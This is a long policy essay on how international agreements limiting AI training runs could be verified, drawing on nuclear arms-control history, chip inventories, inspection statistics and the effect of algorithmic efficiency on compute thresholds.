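Under START I, the parties solved the warhead problem with counting rules. They assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile and multiplied it by the number of missiles of that type. An SS-18 counted as ten warheads, so the 154 that the Soviet Union could keep counted as 1,540, even if some carried fewer. Inspectors only had to check that no missile carried more than its assigned number. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile but kept a fixed number for bombers, counting each as one warhead.

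Under both treaties, the two sides exchanged lists of weapons that included serial numbers and dimensions, so an inspector with a tape measure could check whether a missile was the type its owner claimed. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains why it also helped to list the weapons base by base. If Russia reported a number for every base, a visit to one base could expose a false report, whereas the United States would have to find a large share of all Russian missiles to disprove a national total.

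The INF Treaty, START I and New START allowed between 10 and 28 inspections a year. These small quotas could still deter cheating because the host did not know which base the inspectors would choose. Suppose a country breaks the rules at three of its 30 bases. If inspectors visit ten different bases at random, they have a 72% chance of choosing at least one of the three.

The parties also watched some factories. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari describe the 30 Americans who lived beside a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia for 13 years and watched every truck that left. The monitors never entered the plant. They examined only objects large enough to hold a banned missile, and could X-ray them if necessary. The United States and Russia left this method out of New START, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

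*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 by how thorough their verification is. START I comes first with 59 and New START second with 57. The ranking depends on weights the researchers chose, but their explanation for it is plausible. Washington and Moscow had similar forces, so they had similar reason to demand strict checks and a similar amount to reveal. The United States has far more AI computing power than China, so it would have more to show inspectors.

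A count also goes out of date once inspections stop. The two sides suspended New START inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. Both governments promised to stay within the limits, but *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out that neither could easily confirm that the other had kept its promise. Missile forces change slowly, so the last inspections remained informative for some time. Companies install AI chips much faster than states build missiles, so a year-old count of chips would be a poor guide to the current number.

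### Factories, chips, data centers and power

Advanced chips come from a small number of factories. Baker found that the leading manufacturers, including TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China, each reported fewer than 20 modern plants. Inspectors could put meters on the chipmaking machines, track purchases of materials and monitor the gates, as they did at the Votkinsk missile plant. Chips would be harder to catch at the gates than missiles because they are small enough to carry out in a pocket. TSMC makes most of the world's leading AI chips, so an American–Chinese agreement would also depend on access to factories in Taiwan, whose government Beijing does not recognize.

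After manufacture, each chip could carry a serial number that is hard to counterfeit. Owners would report where their chips were, and each government would combine the reports into a national inventory. States already do something similar with uranium and plutonium. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state without nuclear weapons declares all its nuclear material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check the accounts.

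Data centers are easier to find than chips, and there are far fewer of them. Baker cites estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centers worldwide, only some of which hold advanced AI chips. New START's quota of 18 visits a year would be too small even for 100 sites, because each would have only an 18% chance of a visit. The IAEA carries out about 2,900 inspections a year, enough to visit each of 1,000 sites almost three times.

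Electricity use can help analysts find a data center, but they can't determine from it what is inside, because a factory or an ordinary cloud-computing center may use as much. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes accounting for chips instead.

### How large is a run of 10²⁶ operations?

Suppose an agreement covers training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. In 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, one chip performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations. A developer would therefore need about 32,000 chips to finish the run in that time. If each draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the run needs about 45 megawatts.

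That is a lot of electricity, but much less than the largest sites now use. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data center, at about 946 megawatts. At 1.4 kilowatts a chip, the site could carry out 21 such runs at once.

Inspectors would need to check only a small random sample of the chips. Suppose a country has declared a million chips and secretly moves 32,000 of them to a hidden site. An inspector picks 71 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips. Each chip has a 96.8% chance of still being in place, so the chance that all 71 are is 0.968⁷¹, or about 10%. The inspector therefore has about a 90% chance of discovering that some are missing. The IAEA aims for a similar probability of detection with the most sensitive nuclear material.

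The table repeats the calculation for runs of other sizes. The last column shows how many chips an inspector would have to check for a 90% chance of finding one missing.

| Training run (FLOP) | Chips needed for 90 days | Power | Share of Colossus 2's power | Chips to check out of a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | About 3 | 4.5 kilowatts | Less than 0.001% | About 540,000 |
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.45 megawatts | 0.05% | About 7,200 |
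| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 megawatts | 5% | 71 |
| 5 × 10²⁶, roughly the size of Grok 4 | 160,000 | 225 megawatts | 24% | 14 |

Counting works well for the largest runs and badly for small ones. An agreement covering only runs above 10²⁶ could rely on a few thousand spot checks a year worldwide. If the threshold were 10²⁴, inspectors would have to check about a hundred times as many chips to be equally confident.

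### Checking a declared run

Suppose an American company plans a run of 10²⁶ operations at a data center with 100,000 chips. It declares the run's size and dates and the chips' serial numbers to the US government, which passes the declaration to China. Chinese or international inspectors then visit the site and ask to see a random sample of the chips. They also search for undeclared chips, compare the building with its floor plans and look for signs of tampering.

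The inspectors now know what equipment is there, but not what the company is doing with it. In 90 days, 100,000 chips could perform 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations. The declared run of 10²⁶ operations uses only a third of that, so the company has to account for the rest, for example by showing that the other chips were answering customers' questions or standing idle. Otherwise it could secretly carry out a second run, twice as large, in the same building.

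Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to obtain the usage records. The chips could keep a log that is hard to alter. Separate devices could intercept the data passing between chips, since thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly to train one model. Sensors could measure how much power the chips use, and analysts could use this to estimate how much computation the chips performed.

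Inspectors must then check that the records are genuine. During the training run, the company could save copies of the unfinished model at regular intervals. Inspectors would choose two consecutive copies at random, take the earlier one and repeat that part of the training on a small group of chips that both sides trust. If this produces the later copy, that part of the record is probably accurate. The company could not easily invent a whole training history, because it would not know which part inspectors would choose. Inspectors would then add up the verified work and compare the total with the amount of work the chips could have done.

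Power measurements alone would be too imprecise to do this. At a site as large as Colossus 2, a 5% error is 47 megawatts, slightly more than the whole 10²⁶ run needs. The run could therefore go undetected at a very large declared site, though it would be noticeable in a building of its own.

Baker and colleagues add three methods that depend on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. They call the six methods layers, and argue that each could verify compliance by itself if fully developed. A cheater with a 50% chance of getting past each of six independent checks would have less than a 2% chance of getting past all six. But the checks would not be fully independent. For example, the owner of a hidden data center could escape both power sensors and taps, because nobody would know where to install them.

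### Looking for undeclared runs

The IAEA's worst failure shows the danger of checking only what a government declares. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon in secret, partly in buildings next to the declared facilities that inspectors were visiting. Coalition forces ended the program in the 1991 Gulf War, and the IAEA then negotiated agreements called Additional Protocols, which let inspectors visit many more places at short notice.

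Inspectors with wider access still need to know where to look. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the IAEA learned of secret facilities mainly from national intelligence agencies. Baker, who did much of this research as a contractor for OpenAI, concludes that such tips are irreplaceable. To find a secret data center, analysts could check satellite images, electricity records and purchases of chips or cooling equipment, then ask for an inspection.

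Inspectors checking an AI agreement would lack one of the best tools of nuclear inspection. Enriching uranium scatters tiny particles that inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth. These particles can reveal what happened in a building long after its owners have emptied it. A training run leaves no comparable trace, so a country could remove the chips and leave an ordinary warehouse.

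Inspectors would also have less time. The United States took about five years to accuse Russia of developing a missile that violated the INF Treaty. That delay was tolerable because Russia had still deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles five years after the accusation. A 90-day AI training run could be over before an intelligence report led to a request for an inspection, and the developer could copy the finished model anywhere. Inspectors would need either continuous monitoring or records that survived the run. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring as the main method for AI, with visits when something looks wrong.

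### A draft agreement with very low limits

The most demanding published plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025). It proposes a halt that the United States and China would lead and other states would join. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and allow smaller ones freely. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, trained with about 5 × 10²⁴.

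Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how large a training run would produce a dangerous model. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would first locate existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use and tips. Owners would have to move any large group of chips to a monitored facility. The draft defines a large group as more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips so they could tell whether a company was training a new model or running an existing one. The researchers hope tamper-resistant chip features would later make some inspections unnecessary.

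A limit of 16 chips would slow a lone cheater. At the speed used above, 16 chips would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. But someone who secretly linked 20 groups of 16 could finish in about 90 days if the connections were fast enough. Each group would be within the limit, and the 320 chips would cost around $10 million. Intelligence agencies can follow projects that cost billions, but many companies and some criminal groups could spend $10 million without attracting much attention.

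A halt on these terms would be more like nuclear safeguards than START I. START I inspectors visited military bases a few times a year, while inspectors under the MIRI draft would be present all the time at civilian sites, including many that have nothing to do with frontier AI. The draft would also restrict research into better training methods, which involves nothing inspectors could count.

### Chips already sold and chips nobody declared

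Many chips would already be in use when any inventory began. Manufacturers know how many chips they sold and who first bought them, but owners can resell them or move them abroad. An inventory organized by country would also miss Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries, so governments would have to report who uses each chip as well as where it is.

American officials could compare a Chinese declaration with the sales records of Nvidia and other American companies, but they would have no similar records for chips that Chinese factories made for Chinese customers. China could check much less of an American declaration, since most of the records belong to American companies or their suppliers.

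Smuggled chips make the starting count especially unreliable. In a 2025 study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range shows how little outsiders know about these chips. At the speed in the example, 140,000 chips could carry out four runs of 10²⁶ operations at once, and even 10,000 could complete one in less than ten months. However, many of the smuggled chips are older or belong to different companies, so no single developer could use them all this way.

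For its inventory to be complete, China would have to list the chips its companies obtained in violation of American export controls. The companies would then be admitting to the violations, and might expose the dealers who still supply them. The United States would probably have to promise not to punish past purchases.

### Which tools work now?

Many AI chips already have security features that could help inspectors. Secure boot lets a chip start only with software its manufacturer has approved. Confidential computing protects data from other users of the same machine, including the company that operates it. Companies designed both mainly to stop hackers and dishonest employees, but in an arms control agreement the possible cheater would be a government that owned the chips, could take them apart and had years to look for a weakness.

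The governments would also have to trust each other's chip suppliers. China might suspect that an American chip contained a hidden way for American agencies to spy on China or switch the chip off. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in one of its chips, which the company denied. American officials would have similar doubts about Chinese chips. Inspectors could in theory scan a finished chip and compare its layout with the published design, but Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved research problem.

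| Tool | Record | What an AI agreement would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations, serial numbers and random inspections | Decades of use for missiles and nuclear material | Consent to use them for chips |
| Satellites and other intelligence | Decades of use in arms control | A way to learn what the chips in a building are doing |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Use in nuclear inspections | Evidence that staff would reveal a secret their government wanted to keep |
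| Security features in chips | Commercial use | Proof that a state could not defeat them |
| Devices that intercept data between chips | Proposal | Suitable devices and a way to interpret the data |
| Power sensors that estimate computation | Meters exist, but the method is a proposal | Accurate estimates of how much power a given task should use |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Research proposals | Tests for faked data and code, and chips that both sides trust |

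The entries on hardware follow Baker and colleagues' survey of July 2025, a working paper that drew on 18 expert interviews and had not yet been peer-reviewed. They expect that cheaters could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. They also call for pilot projects and for friendly experts to attack the methods to find weaknesses. A year later, Andersson Sundén and colleagues were still discussing how to design an inspection agency for AI. They noted that it might struggle to hire, because IAEA and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year and senior AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. By late 2026, only the methods that need no new hardware had been used under any arms control agreement, and no agreement had applied them to AI chips.

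Baker recommends starting with an incomplete system, as the nuclear powers did. The IAEA's first inspections covered only research reactors, and the United States and the Soviet Union tried inspections on medium-range missiles before extending them to long-range ones. A declaration agreement could likewise begin with chip inventories and visits at the largest data centers. But Scher and colleagues warn that verification will become harder if chips spread and more companies learn to make them. States can also be slow to repair a weak agreement. Each country had to accept its own Additional Protocol with the IAEA, and many still had not done so three decades after inspectors missed Iraq's secret program. The first AI agreement would need a procedure for adding new sites and methods without a new round of ratification.

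## How far does software progress undermine a count of chips?

A silo that American analysts counted in 1972 still held one missile when SALT I lapsed in 1977, but the missiles were carrying more warheads and becoming more accurate. If a warhead has a 50% chance of landing close enough to destroy a silo, halving its typical miss distance raises that chance to about 94%, and satellite images would not show the improvement.

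Greater accuracy made each missile more dangerous but no easier to hide, because a country that wanted to threaten its rival's silos still had to build missiles and test them in flights that foreign radars could track. But better AI methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs to train an equally capable model. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations might cover every dangerous training run in the year the parties sign and miss many a few years later.

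Researchers usually measure gains in algorithmic efficiency by how much less computation is needed each year to reach a fixed level of capability. If efficiency triples in a year, a training run that needed 90,000 chips needs 30,000 a year later.

### How fast does the required computation fall?

The most cited estimate is that better methods cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) compared how well 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted standard collections of English text. They fitted a formula in which a model's errors depend on its size, the amount of training data and the year. The effect of the year, with size and data held constant, is their measure of progress in methods. They found that the computation needed halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval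 4.5 to 14.3 months), which means it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.3). The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, and excludes the later training that produced reasoning models.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about six times a year by the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They put 179 models on a single scale using the results of 38 tests, and assumed that

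C = k ln F + b,

where C is a model's capability, F its training compute, k the gain from more computation and b the quality of the methods. To find k, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta had trained the models within each family by the same methods but with different amounts of computation. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the required computation fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. The result depends heavily on k, which comes from only 12 models. One Llama family alone gives four times a year and another gives 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50.

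The highest of the three estimates, 16 to 60 times a year, comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It measures how quickly the training compute needed to match a capability falls after someone first reaches it. For each of a series of test scores, MIRI's researcher found the models that had reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. The median line showed compute falling by a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average gave a factor of about 60. The median is the safer figure, because each line rests on between two and eight models and the slopes run from 2 to 30,000 times a year. The researcher's best guess was 20, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

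*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* also compares two models from Alibaba. The newer one came out seven and a half months later, used about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. At that pace, the training compute needed for a given score would fall about 40-fold a year. But the newer model produces much longer answers, so some of the computation moved from training to use.

The estimates differ partly because catch-up includes what a developer learns from models that others have already trained, which the 2024 estimate mostly excludes. Developers may also tune recent models to do well on popular tests, which would exaggerate the progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) offers some support for the low end. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, it finds that the computation needed to run a model of fixed capability has fallen at close to the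 rate in the 2024 estimate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which reviews the whole literature, gives a guess of about ten times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

### What would inspectors still find after two years?

The table applies each rate to a run that needs 10²⁶ operations today, with the same chips, 90-day schedule and spot checks as before.

| Yearly fall in required computation | Computation needed after two years (FLOP) | Chips | Power | Chips to check out of a million |
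|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 megawatts | 71 |
| 3 times (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | 5 megawatts | About 640 |
| 6 times (Ho and colleagues, 2025) | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 900 | 1.3 megawatts | About 2,600 |
| 16 times (MIRI, median) | 3.9 × 10²³ | 125 | 180 kilowatts | About 18,000 |
| 60 times (MIRI, weighted average) | 2.8 × 10²² | 9 | 13 kilowatts | About 230,000 |

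A good chip inventory would still reveal a run on 3,600 chips and probably one on 900, although neither would stand out in a satellite image. A run on 125 chips would fit in one room. Nine chips are slightly more than one standard server holds, and fewer than the 16 that the MIRI draft treaty would let anyone own without monitoring. If software efficiency tripled each year, the run would shrink to 16 chips in about seven years, or in about four if efficiency grew sixfold each year. Faster chips would shorten these times.

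The bottom row is probably too pessimistic. A catch-up rate applies only after someone has trained the larger model, so a country could not rely on it to reach a new capability first. The gains may also be smaller on small clusters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that switching to the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about six at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. If newer methods follow the same pattern, the computation needed will fall more slowly for small training runs than for large ones. But those experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, a tiny fraction of what a leading model uses.

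### Capability that a training count misses

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and they often do better with more computation at that stage. A training threshold does not count this computation, which *Beyond Training* (2026) describes as a way to reach leading capabilities without any additional training compute. Governments could also set a threshold for computation at the time of use, but that threshold too would decay as software improved. However, Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that if a dangerous task took a great deal of computation, it might be possible only on large clusters that inspectors already monitored.

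Distillation trains one model to imitate another, so a model can be more capable than the size of its own training run suggests. In an early case that Epoch AI describes, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capability of the model it learned from, with about 3% of the training compute. An inspector could verify every operation in the smaller run and still misjudge the model's capability. If both countries obeyed a compute cap, any new model used for distillation would also have been trained under the cap, but the models that companies had trained before the agreement would still be available.

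Someone who obtains a copy of a model does not need to train it, so a country with a stolen model could pass every check on its training runs. Barnett, who works at MIRI, notes that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Under the INF Treaty, each side could watch the other destroy its missiles, but no government can show its rival that it has deleted every copy of a file. Barnett concludes that governments should prevent the training of dangerous models, because controlling them afterward would mean monitoring even small clusters.

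Developers may also learn to spread one large run over many small sites. Daley calls this an accounting problem, since inspectors must decide which pieces of work belong to the same run. Governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters, but would then have to inspect many more businesses.

### AI systems that do AI research

All these estimates describe progress made mainly by human researchers. If AI systems took over much of the work, efficiency could rise faster. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) models this feedback by making the growth rate of software quality, A, proportional to A^(λ−β). λ reflects how much improvements in software speed up research, and β reflects how much harder each further improvement is to find. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows if it is smaller. The paper assumes that training efficiency initially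 doubles every 4.5 months, a rate of slightly more than sixfold a year.

The time needed for a thousandfold gain depends heavily on λ − β. Such a gain takes ten doublings, or 45 months at a steady pace. To illustrate with invented values, if λ − β is 0.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, and all ten take 15 months. If it is −0.5, each doubling takes 41% longer than the last, and all ten take 28 years. A thousandfold gain would reduce a run of 10²⁶ operations to 10²³, which needs 32 chips.

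Existing estimates do not show which case is more likely. In the accelerating case, according to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, hardware limits would not stop AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly. But Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the largest past advances needed a lot of computation to develop and test. If that remains true, an agreement that limited chips would also slow the search for better methods.

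Inspectors would struggle to detect an automated research program. It might run a finished model on chips that also serve customers, so the amount of computation would not reveal its purpose. By the time its results appeared in a new model, the old threshold could be too high.

### Would both sides bear the risk equally?

As software progress reduces the number of chips a training run needs, a secret run becomes easier in either country. But American officials would probably expect their own country's compliance to be more visible than China's. American companies report large purchases to investors, their employees talk to journalists, and Congress can question company executives. Officials who share Dodge's view that the United States keeps even the spirit of its agreements would think it unlikely to cheat, but would see a growing chance that China could.

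In the earlier example with a small American lead, the agreement stopped being worthwhile when the chance of undetected cheating rose from 30% to 50%. Better training methods could raise the chance by that much while an agreement was in force. The United States might then be right to sign the agreement and right to leave it a few years later, even if China had never cheated.

Chinese officials have reasons to worry too. The United States has far more chips, so a hidden group of 3,600 would be easier to overlook there. American laboratories can also run more experiments and may find better methods first. But distillation and theft mostly benefit the country that is behind, and methods that require fewer chips help the country with fewer chips more. On balance, the United States has more to lose from an outdated threshold, at least while it leads in both chips and models.

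An American government in that position would probably ask for more inspections. Daley notes that in early 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, while Nikita Khrushchev had proposed three. No instrument could settle the difference, because each number depended on how much uncertainty a government would tolerate. Daley expects a similar fight over when better training methods have made a compute threshold obsolete, and expects opponents of an agreement to present every possible evasion as proof that the agreement can't be verified.

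### The largest runs remain large

Reaching a given level of capability takes less computation each year, but training the best models does not. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and attributed 80–90% of the performance differences among leading models to training computation. In their data, the computation used to train the top models grew roughly 5,000-fold, while improvements shared across the field had the same effect as 7.5 times more computation.

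*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. If that continued for two years, a developer that now trains with 10²⁶ operations would then use 2.5 × 10²⁷. At today's chip speeds, that would take about 800,000 chips, a number inspectors could hardly miss.

Below the frontier, by contrast, Mertens and colleagues found that the computation needed to reach a modest score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell 50-fold among major developers, and almost 8,000-fold when small ones were included. The value of a chip count therefore depends on what a government fears. If it mainly fears being surprised by its rival's best model, it can keep watching the largest training runs. If it fears any model that could help someone make a pathogen, it has to worry about ever smaller runs, and counting chips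 will eventually fail.

### Changing the threshold

The parties could lower the threshold as methods improve. If software efficiency tripled each year, a cap of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two to stay equally strict. SALT I set its limits for five years. A compute cap fixed for that long would end up 243 times too high if efficiency tripled each year, and almost 7,800 times too high if it grew sixfold each year.

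The EU's AI law offers a model for changing thresholds quickly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that the European Commission can revise the law's thresholds without full parliamentary approval, and suggests using tests of models' capabilities to decide where a threshold should be. But the Commission regulates companies, while the United States and China would each have to accept new limits on themselves. Every reduction would also bar American companies from training runs that had been legal the year before. Finke expects the parties to an agreement to raise the limit as AI becomes safer, so they could disagree about whether to raise or lower it.

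A fixed schedule of reductions would avoid yearly negotiations but could fall behind sudden advances. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the required computation by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of progress at once. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted" because the relationship between computation and risk keeps changing.

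Test scores could give some warning that progress had sped up. In simulations, Ho, Denain and colleagues could usually detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months. But their method also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration, and it could not detect progress in a model that a government kept secret.

### Watching researchers

The parties could also try to slow progress in methods by restricting research, as the MIRI draft would. Scher and colleagues propose checking compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Inspectors would also confirm that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since a new method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research. Barnett adds that a government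 would find it hard to recruit the best of them for a secret program without anyone noticing.

Interviews seem workable for a small group of well-known scientists, but much less so for an entire industry. Many of the researchers work for private companies, and some would move to countries outside the agreement. A state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centers would probably keep them away from its classified research too. Barnett acknowledges that interviews would be far less useful once AI systems could do the research.

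### Which agreements would last?

Software progress does little harm to an incident notice, which relies on governments reporting what has happened rather than on measuring anyone's computation.

A declaration agreement could last if its threshold rose with the size of the largest runs. For example, the parties could declare any run more than a tenth the size of the largest declared so far. They would still have warning of each other's leading models, but not of later models that matched them using smaller runs. A missed run would also do less harm than under a cap, because neither side would have given up any capability in return for the other's promise. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that the parties would have to monitor more chips each year if they wanted to track every run that reached a fixed capability.

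A fixed compute cap would slow progress without stopping it. If the computation used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year and efficiency grows threefold, the combined effect is like using 15 times more computation each year. A cap at the current size would leave only the threefold gain. In the equation that Ho, Denain and colleagues use, capability rises with the logarithm of computation, so leading models would keep improving at about 40% of their previous speed, or about 53% if efficiency grew sixfold a year. The slowdown could give governments and safety researchers time, but inspectors would find it harder each year to rule out a secret run that reached a given capability. The cap would therefore need to be lowered regularly. It would also need a short term, so that each government could decide whether it still trusted the count.

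Of the four agreements, a halt is the most vulnerable to software progress, because it is meant to stop every new model beyond a certain capability, however little computation the model takes. It is also the only one that could slow that progress, by restricting research. If the restrictions worked, inspectors could rely on counting chips for much longer. Otherwise the count would become less useful each year, and the parties could not undo what researchers had learned. A halt would therefore be easier to verify if it began soon, while dangerous models still took thousands of chips to train.

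## What changes when the same models serve business and the military?

Inspectors who visit a data center to check a training run will also learn other things. The same chips may train a model that banks, drug companies and intelligence agencies all use. A government that does not intend to cheat may still refuse inspections because it fears what else the inspectors will see.

### Why states refuse inspectors

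Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states seldom agree to limit arms because inspectors would see too much. Two states that arm against each other would both be better off agreeing on the likely result and keeping the large sums they spend on weapons. Fear of cheating does not fully explain why they seldom do, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let inspectors in. But access that shows whether a base holds banned missiles may also show how to attack the base.

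In their model, one state could arm and the other watches it. An agreement has to meet two requirements. The watching state must have a high enough chance of detecting cheating to deter it. It must also not learn so much that it would gain more from attacking, or building up its own forces, than from keeping the agreement. If satellites and spies can detect enough, the states do not need inspectors. Otherwise they need a level of access that meets both requirements, and such a level may not exist.

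A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the requirements collide. Suppose an agreement would save two states 10 between them. A secret weapons program would cost a cheater 1 and have a 20% chance of producing a weapon worth 30, so cheating is worth 0.2 × 30 − 1 = 5. The cheater loses its share of the 10 if inspectors catch it, or if the program succeeds and the weapon becomes known. But the inspecting state also needs a share at least as large as the value of the secrets its inspectors learn, or it will use those secrets. If the secrets are worth x and the chance of detection is d, the agreement works only if

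(10 − x) × (0.2 + 0.8d) ≥ 5.

| Value of the secrets revealed | Left to reward compliance | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 38% |
| 2 | 8 | 53% |
| 4 | 6 | 79% |
| 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 6 | 4 | No agreement possible |

Inspectors usually need more access to detect cheating better, but more access also reveals more secrets, which means detection has to be better still. In the full model, if inspections revealed only whether each state was complying, two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could keep adding inspectors until they caught all cheating.

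Coe and Vaynman test the argument on arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. One case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors until the United States invaded in 2003. The office that concealed the weapons programs also protected Saddam Hussein, and inspectors wanted to search the palaces where he lived. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed people on earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took his resistance as proof that he was hiding weapons.

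Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspectors, because a spy could see a large hull during the years it took to build. They failed to agree on limits for armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how small its military stocks were. Its naval minister spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard," and officials feared that if the French found out, they would stop believing Britain's promise to defend France.

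In the Iraqi case, the United States probably did not want any agreement that left Hussein in power. Coe and Vaynman also think a government seeking superiority should prefer to get it cheaply, by agreement, but that requires a rival willing to give up equality. Soviet leaders were not willing to do so over missile defense. Fear of exposure is one of several obstacles to arms control, and it is most serious where inspectors would have to visit places that hold many unrelated secrets.

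### Technologies that are hard to tell apart and used everywhere

Vaynman and Volpe ask which technologies create such places. They observe that nearly every technology has both civilian and military uses, so dual use alone can't explain why states have limited some technologies and not others. They look instead at distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use, and integration, which is how widely the armed forces and the economy use it.

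How easily outsiders can tell military from civilian versions of a technology depends on what the versions look like, whether they come from different production processes, where and how states deploy them, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship because it has heavy guns and armor, but the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. When outsiders cannot tell the two uses apart, they need more intelligence or more inspections to detect cheating.

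Integration depends on how many uses a technology has and how cheaply people can adapt it to new ones. The more widely a country uses a technology, the more an inspection can harm that country. A rival's inspectors would learn little about the host's tanks or aircraft from a nuclear power plant, but at a drone factory they could learn the weak points of many other drones, how many the country could build in a war, and the trade secrets of companies that make commercial ones.

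| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects. Long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites | Agreements with limited inspections or none. Warships, combat aircraft, tanks |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Agreements with intrusive inspections. Nuclear fuel, chemical weapons | The "dead zone." Cyber weapons, recent drones, modern biotechnology, satellites since 1970 |

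Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to deliver them. The data set has 29 cases because some technologies changed over time, as long-range missiles did once they moved into silos. Military and civilian uses were easy to tell apart in 18 cases, of which 16 involved widely used technologies and two involved technologies with few uses. They were hard to tell apart in the other 11, of which six involved technologies with few uses and five involved widely used ones. States reached only one agreement on any of those last five, the Biological Weapons Convention, and it has no system of inspection.

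Nuclear fuel shows how states can overcome one of the two problems. The same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, so only inspectors can tell which it is doing. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors to steal their nuclear industry's secrets. But they did not fear that inspections would endanger their armed forces, and they saw that inspections would reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

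The pattern is clear enough to take seriously, but five cases are a small basis for a rule, and some of them involved other obstacles. For example, nobody has had much reason to limit motor vehicles. Vaynman and Volpe say that the balance of power and domestic politics also matter, and that they are isolating the effect of technology.

### The anti-satellite talks

The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times to limit weapons that destroy satellites, in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. Both saw that an arms race in space could make war more likely, and in some of the same years they were negotiating successfully about missiles.

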